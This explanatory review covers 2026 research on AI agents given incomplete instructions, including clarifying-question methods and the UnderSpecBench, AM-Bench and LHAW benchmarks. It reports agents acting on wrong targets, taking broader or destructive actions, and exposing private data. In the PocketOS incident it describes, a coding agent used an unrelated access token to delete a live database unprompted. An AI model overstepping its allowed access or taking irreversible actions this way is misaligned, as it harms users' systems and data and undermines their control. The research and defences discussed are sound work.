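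Matsnev tested five models on household and shopping tasks after removing information from half of the tasks, so that a request might become "put a mug somewhere". The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (how often a question concerned an incomplete request) and recall (how often an incomplete request led to a question). On household tasks, the average F1 score was 73% higher than with a single confidence number and 36% higher than with a method that also kept past confidence in the agent's memory.

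The results are modest in absolute terms. An agent that always asked would have an F1 score of about 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1). The averages with two numbers were 0.68 for household tasks and 0.46 for shopping. But F1 doesn't show everything the models achieved. When GPT-5.1 asked about a household task, the request was incomplete 94% of the time, but it asked about only 48% of the incomplete household requests and 11% of the incomplete shopping requests. GPT-5.1 is newer than any model in QuestBench, though not among the strongest of late 2026, and it, too, often failed to ask.

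The models also used the scale differently. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 did best with a threshold of 0.25 and hardly ever asked at 0.75, while DeepSeek-v3.2 did best at 0.75. A calibration set like KnowNo's could help choose a threshold for each model. The extra assessment slightly reduced task success, which averaged 28.6% across all the tests with a single confidence number and 27.0% with two. Matsnev found failed runs in which the agent had spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete.

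### Looking before asking

A robot can sometimes find the missing detail in its surroundings. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to "locate the barrel with the hazardous content" without knowing where the barrels are or what makes one hazardous. The system, CLUE, uses a language model to list what might matter and finds candidate objects on a map that the robot builds as it moves. In this task, the robot rules out one object that isn't a barrel, pulls tarps off two that are, reads the signs underneath and finds the dangerous chemicals. After each observation, the language model updates its account of what the robot has confirmed, what it has ruled out and what is still uncertain.

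The researchers ran 15 tasks with a four-legged robot, indoors and outdoors.

| Method | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions from a person who knew the answer | 14 of 15 | 175 seconds |
| CLUE | 13 of 15 | 223 seconds |
| A plan from the same map, with no checking along the way | 3 of 15 | 115 seconds |

The method without checking usually failed because it accepted the first match on the map, even when that match was wrong. Each method attempted each task only once, so the one-task difference between the first two rows means little, but CLUE's lead over the third row is large.

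Ravichandran and colleagues assume that the robot can see the necessary information once it looks in the right place. This is true of a sign on a barrel and might be true of a date on a tea tin, but it isn't true of a preference that leaves no trace, such as wanting to save the good leaves for guests. In one of its two failures, CLUE misread the request. A user needed something to carry the robot outside, and CLUE suggested a packing box instead of a cart.

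Looking also carries a penalty, which the robot can weigh against the penalty for asking. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 for inspecting the two cups and 2 for asking. Inspection has a 40% chance of settling the choice between them, perhaps because one is broken, and otherwise leaves the odds unchanged. Looking first and asking only if necessary gives an average penalty of 0.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.7, so the robot should look first. If inspection had less than a 25% chance of settling the choice, the robot should ask immediately.

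The tradeoff between asking and searching changes again when one person supervises several tasks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that searching for the missing information leaves the person free to help with the other tasks, but uses time the agent could spend on work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the agent asks instead, it can do that work while it waits for the reply. Each failed search also makes the next one slightly less likely to succeed.

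## Coding and web agents given incomplete instructions: measurements from 2026

A coding agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files and calls online services through a harness, the software that gives it context and tools. Many harnesses can ask the user to approve each command, but this may be a weak safeguard. Users can turn the requests off, and *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that users of its agent Claude Code approve 93% of them. An agent that guesses wrong about an incomplete instruction can therefore change a live system before anyone notices.

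### One task in 32 wordings

Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 tasks from the work of keeping software running, such as deleting an old branch of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They based each task on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. Each task comes in 32 wordings, which makes 2,208 requests in all. The wordings differ in three ways:

- how clearly the request states the action (four levels),
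- how precisely it identifies the object, from a unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects (four levels),
- whether it describes a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would spread (two levels).

The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same in all 32 variants, so differences in behaviour come from the wording. After each run, a program compares the system's state with its state before the run. The run counts as a safe success only if the agent changed the intended object and did nothing else. It counts as a boundary crossing if the agent acted on the wrong object, or did something broader or more destructive than the task needed.

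The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in three harnesses, with approval requests turned off. The precision of the target made the largest difference.

| All agents together | Target named exactly | Vaguest reference |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted, share of all runs | 70.9% | 59.5% |
| Safe success, share of runs with an action | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Wrong target, share of runs with an action | 9.6% | 75.1% |
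| Too broad or destructive, share of runs with an action | 31.4% | 87.0% |
| Safe success, share of all runs | about 48% | about 5% |
| Crossed a boundary, share of all runs | about 23% | about 54% |

The last two rows are the rates for runs with an action, multiplied by the share of runs that had one. With the vaguest references, agents were slightly less likely to act, but they were nearly always wrong when they did. Judging by the logs, they typically picked a plausible object from the surroundings and went ahead. At that level of vagueness, an agent needs a good inference or luck to succeed safely, and asking a question would often be the best response.

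An unclear action reduced safe success by less. Among runs with an action, safe success fell from 50.9% when the action was stated most clearly to 29.4% when it was stated least clearly. If the request names one object, the agent can often work out what the user wants done with it.

The overall rates depend heavily on which runs one counts.

| Harness and model | Acted | Asked a question | Crossed a boundary, of all runs | Crossed a boundary, of runs with an action |
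|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 38.3% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 10.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% | 55.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 44.5% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 31.8% | 32.6% | 67.8% |

Agents crossed a boundary in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract gives the higher range but does not include the fact that it excludes runs with no action. DeepSeek-v4 was no worse than the others when it acted, but it acted so often that it crossed the most boundaries overall. It also had the most safe successes, 36.8% of all runs, so it would come first in a ranking by completed tasks.

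The possible damage hardly affected behaviour. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared one. Of the runs in which agents acted, 42.4% succeeded safely with a contained system and 43.0% with a shared one. Ji and colleagues note that two levels of possible damage make a weaker test than four, but the difference was close to zero for every agent.

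The kind of system mattered more. In areas such as code repositories and build files, agents acted too broadly in 14% to 38% of runs. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure settings, where one change can affect much more than the object the user named. The infrastructure group has few tasks, so its exact figure is less reliable.

### When agents ask

Agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently more often as the action did. With Claude Code and Haiku, the share of runs with a question rose from 30.2% when the action was clearest to 33.9% and then 63.1% at the next two levels, but fell to 49.6% when it was least clear. A larger possible loss raised the share only from 42.0% to 47.1%.

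Ji and colleagues argue that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask. If it finds three old branches, it can ask which one the user means. A warning that the system is shared signals danger but doesn't show which fact is missing. The methods for choosing questions in the household tests start from a list of things the user might mean, and they have the same limitation.

The harness also affects how often a model asks questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped with a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing an explicit tool for it, but did not test this. A language model sorted the runs in which the agent took no action into questions, refusals and other endings, and a person who checked 100 of these runs agreed with 85 of the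 labels. Refusals made up at most 2.5% of any agent's runs.

### Missing goals and missing rules

An agent can complete a task but break a rule along the way. Huang and colleagues measure completion and compliance separately in AM-Bench, released in October 2026. A run is complete if the agent produces the required result through the required steps. It is compliant if the agent breaks none of the rules in the full version of the task, including rules missing from the version the agent received. A successful run must be both complete and compliant.

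The experiment used 48 tasks adapted from two existing test sets, including counting the lines in a file, setting directory permissions and writing a sales report. Each task had a full version and six incomplete ones. Five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions.

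| Information | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs with a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | not reported | not applicable |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
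| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

When the goal was missing, most runs ended with the task unfinished and no rule broken. For GLM-5.3 in Codex, 112 of the runs with a missing goal ended this way, but the agent had asked a question in only 55 of them. Agents used the most tokens when the context was ambiguous, about 181,000 per run compared with 107,000 with full information, probably because they were comparing possible sources.

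When agents were not told the constraints, they finished slightly more tasks than with full information, but every run they finished broke a rule. A test that measured only completion would not have detected these violations.

Repeated runs provide some evidence that agents guess at ambiguous goals. With full information, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts in 85.0% of cases and all three times in 67.0%. With an ambiguous goal, they succeeded at least once in 39.7% of cases and all three times in 10.8%. If agents reliably worked out the intended goal, these last two figures would be much closer together.

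The two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Luna, had the highest success rates with full information but the lowest average rates across the six incomplete versions, at 17.0% and 13.6% respectively. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest average on the incomplete versions, 24.8%. An agent's success rate on well-specified tasks is therefore a poor predictor of how it will perform on vague ones.

### Estimating what answers would have changed

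The last column of the AM-Bench table is an estimate. Wherever an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of that run with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of the task. The estimated gain in success is

gain = share of runs with a question × (average success on the full versions − success observed in those runs).

When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs, and an answer would raise success in those runs by about 75.5 percentage points, for an overall gain of 0.318 × 75.5 ≈ 24 points. When constraints were missing, agents asked in 4.9% of runs, and an answer would raise success in those runs by about 64.8 points, for an overall gain of 0.049 × 64.8 ≈ 3.2 points. The second gain is smaller mainly because agents rarely asked. If they had asked about constraints in 31.8% of runs, with the same benefit per run, the gain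 would have been about 21 points.

An agent can't get far without a goal, so it has a reason to ask for one, but it can keep working when a rule is missing. This fits the UnderSpecBench result that agents asked about unclear targets much more readily than about possible damage.

The estimate is generous in two ways. It assumes that any answer restores all the missing information, so an agent that asks only about the output format is treated as if it had also been told every forbidden tool. It also ignores anything the agent did before asking, so a run could count as a success even if the agent had already opened a file of passwords.

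Again, how often an agent asked for clarification depended on the combination of model and harness. Averaged over the incomplete versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in the NullClaw harness and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw (19.4%) than in NullClaw (10.5%).

### Rules that nobody stated

One could object that the 0% penalizes agents for breaking rules they never received. The objection is stronger for one AM-Bench task, in which the agent has to find three times for a customer meeting and draft an invitation. In the full version, the request forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that they expose private data and aren't needed. The version with missing constraints omits the ban and the warnings. It also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful" before finishing,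 so an agent that opens the validation packet is following its instructions.

For tasks like this, the 0% is weak evidence of the agent's judgement. The new request removed the ban and also invited the banned action, and the test can't separate the effects of these two changes. The instructions for writing the variants allow such invitations, so other tasks may have the same problem. Compliance was 98.7% when the request included the rules, so the results don't show that agents ignore rules.

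The result is still useful to someone who delegates work, because the user's private data is exposed whether or not the agent is to blame. GLM-5.3 in Codex exposed sensitive data in 0.7% of runs with full information and 95.0% of runs with the constraints missing, and it finished the task in most of the runs with exposure. The agents therefore showed little caution about credentials or private records unless they were mentioned in the request.

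The version with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test because, in the meeting task, it keeps a ban on clearly secret material. Average compliance was still only 46.6%. But the tool descriptions were misleading here too, since they presented the protected material as part of completing the submission.

### When the agent can get an answer

LHAW, a study by Pu and colleagues released in February 2026, takes long tasks from three existing test sets and deletes one or two pieces of information from each request. The test sets are MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of online tools; SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software; and TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work. A language model with access to the original request plays a user whom agents can question. It answers only questions about the deleted information and otherwise tells the agent to use its judgement.

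| Test set and model | Original request | Information deleted | Deleted, but agent can ask | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
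| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 | 61.5% | 33.8% | 40.3% | 87% |

Each figure is the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. The drop in the third column depends partly on how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. For MCP-Atlas, they kept only tasks that three reference models could solve. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were among those models, so both start at 100%. They then selected the incomplete requests so that half were ones agents had failed in every trial. The recovery when agents could ask questions is more informative. It was large on MCP-Atlas and much smaller on the office tasks, where the models often fell short even with the original request.

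Agents that ask the user more questions don't always gain more from the answers. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from the user's answers, but GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and Sonnet in 73%, and GPT-5.2 usually asked more questions each time.

A one-sentence note about the user changed how often Sonnet asked questions. In 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, it asked 266 questions when the note said the user was waiting to answer, 124 when it described a busy executive, and 186 when there was no note. The answers raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the busy one. The 142 additional questions to the waiting user therefore added about 9 points, roughly half as much as the first 124.

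Missing constraints were much easier to recover in LHAW than in AM-Bench. In LHAW, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 36.7% of MCP-Atlas requests with a deleted constraint, and its success rate rose by 40.8 points when it could ask questions. The two studies define "constraint" differently. In LHAW it is usually a threshold, filter or time limit that affects the result, such as what makes a customer a "top" customer. In AM-Bench it is a rule about what the agent may do or open. An agent that has to list the top customers can see that it needs a definition, but an agent scheduling a meeting has no similar reason to ask whether it may open a file.

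The results also seem to conflict on whether vague information is worse than missing information. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could be particularly hard, because agents confidently assumed a meaning, whereas deleting the detail completely might have led them to ask. In AM-Bench, missing information led to lower success than ambiguous information in all three categories (goal, context and constraints). Part of the difference is that nobody answered the AM-Bench agents' questions. The agents asked more than twice as often about a missing goal as about an ambiguous one, and if those questions are treated as answered, estimated success is 36.6% with a missing goal and 31.6% with an ambiguous one. For context and constraints, missing information still leads to lower success.

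### Storing the wrong lesson

An incomplete request can also affect later tasks if the agent learns from its own experience. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two methods in which a language model writes notes after each task and the agent reads them during later ones. The first, Agent Workflow Memory, stores step-by-step procedures from successful runs. The second, ReasoningBank, stores more general advice from both successes and failures. The agent, based on GPT-5-mini, worked through hundreds of tasks on websites.

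In one task on a shopping site, the user mentioned jaw bruxism (teeth grinding) and asked to see something that could help. The intended answer was a mouth guard, but the agent recommended seeing a dentist or doctor. The test correctly marked this as a failure but gave no information about what the user had wanted. The system then stored advice to gather details about the patient before giving medical guidance, which was useless for shopping.

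Other notes came from gaps in the note-writing model's information about the test. It had not been told that the agent could use only a web browser, so it often recommended programming interfaces that the agent couldn't reach. It also recommended getting the user's confirmation, which is sensible advice for an ambiguous request, but the test had no user, so such notes could lead the agent to wait until time ran out.

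On the map site, the route planner sometimes failed to load. The agent then estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere and ignores roads. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass, so the method went into the notes and the agent used it more and more. This happened earlier in some runs than in others, by chance.

These lessons may help explain why the methods were unreliable. On WebArena, the main test set, the agent passed 54.8% of tasks without notes and 56.3% with ReasoningBank, a difference small enough to be chance. The tasks were in their usual order, which starts with easier ones. In one shuffled order, the agent with notes passed only 49.8%, which is lower than its score without notes.

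Ye and colleagues then gave the note-writing model the scoring criteria, error messages from the websites and a clearer description of what the agent could do. This raised the result for that order to 52.7% and the result for a second shuffled order by 1.1 points. Both results were still below that of the agent without notes. Underspecification therefore seems to explain part of the problem, but something about learning from hard tasks early on remains unexplained.

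### The PocketOS database

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage their bookings. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the date and identifies the agent as Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Two people directly involved have written about the incident. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, the company that hosted the database, wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

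They agree on the main events. The agent found an access token, a stored key to the Railway account, on the user's machine and used it in a single command that deleted the storage volume holding the database. Nobody had told it to delete anything. Railway's system carried out the command at once, with no confirmation and no way to undo it.

According to Crane, the only source for the other details, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, and took the token from a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data.

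When Crane posted, the company had gone back to a three-month-old backup, and its customers had no record of bookings for people arriving to collect cars. Abdelwahab says Railway later recovered all the data, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Crane wrote that Railway had no way to limit what a token could do, but Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed. He admits that the process of creating a token made it easy to end up with full access.

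When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Many reports present this reply as a confession. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the reply and is therefore not entirely reliable. A language model writes such an explanation after the event, as new text, and it may not describe what led to the command.

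Ji and colleagues cite the case as an example of an incomplete instruction, because the request didn't limit the agent to the staging environment. That explanation is only partly convincing. Crane says the project had explicit safety rules, and the agent's reply quotes one that forbids destructive git commands unless the user requests them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule doesn't literally cover it, but its purpose is clear enough. Crane doesn't give the wording of the original request. On the available evidence, the agent lacked information it could have checked about which environment the volume belonged to, and it also disregarded the purpose of a rule it had.

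Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to every deletion, during which the user can cancel it. The delay gives roughly the same protection as a backup would have given in the case of the file-deleting agent of 1994, and it works however the agent interprets its instructions.

She and colleagues propose checking earlier, before a command runs. Their program, ProvenanceGuard, looks in the request, the tool descriptions and the earlier steps for evidence that supports the agent's choice of tool, the values it has filled in and its interpretation of the request. If evidence is missing, the program blocks the command and can ask the user. On one set of recorded runs it missed 2.1% of unwanted actions, compared with 44.3% for a language model that only judged each action. On another set it missed 18.7%, compared with 32.4%. It also interrupted 13.0% of the runs that were going well, compared with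 31.2%. Such a check should stop a command to delete a volume during a job that never called for deletion, though nobody has tried it on the PocketOS case.

### Does rewarding completion teach agents to guess?

Ji and colleagues argue that training contributes to these failures, because a reward for completing tasks favours agents that act. For example, suppose a request to delete "the old branch" fits four branches equally well. The agent gets a reward of 1 for deleting the right one and 0 for anything else. If nobody answers questions during training, asking earns 0 and a random guess earns 0.25 on average, so the agent learns to guess.

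Two changes would reverse this. With a penalty of *c* for deleting the wrong branch, a guess is worth

0.25 − 0.75*c*,

which is below zero once *c* is more than a third. Even with no penalty, a user who answered questions during training would make asking worth almost 1, minus any charge for the interruption. So a reward for completion favours guessing mainly when training doesn't penalize side effects and has nobody to ask.

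The evidence for this is indirect, because UnderSpecBench, AM-Bench and LHAW test finished models and don't compare ways of training them. In AM-Bench, agents completed 77.5% of tasks when they weren't told the constraints and 77.0% when they had full information, so a reward based on completion alone would have given them no reason to respect the missing constraints. In UnderSpecBench, Haiku and DeepSeek-v4 ran in the same harness, but Haiku asked a question in 38% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 2%. Training probably accounts for much of that gap, but any part of the training could be responsible.

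The haversine estimates come closest to a direct observation, because a reward for correct answers led an agent to repeat a shortcut that was only sometimes right. But the lesson was stored in written notes, and the model didn't change.

Other results complicate the argument. Ramrakhya and colleagues' household robot never succeeded when it was rewarded only for completing the task, even with a user who answered its questions. Sonnet 4.5 asked more than twice as many questions when its instructions described the user as waiting rather than busy, so the prompt's wording strongly affected how often it asked, whatever it had learned about asking in training.

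A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same vague requests, rewarding both for completion but penalizing only one for crossing boundaries, and then compare how often each guesses. UnderSpecBench would suit this test because a program can detect a crossed boundary without a human or a language model as judge. The test would also need newer models, since the most recent ones in these benchmarks (the GPT-5.6 models, GLM-5.3, and the July and August versions of DeepSeek V4) are behind the strongest models of late 2026.
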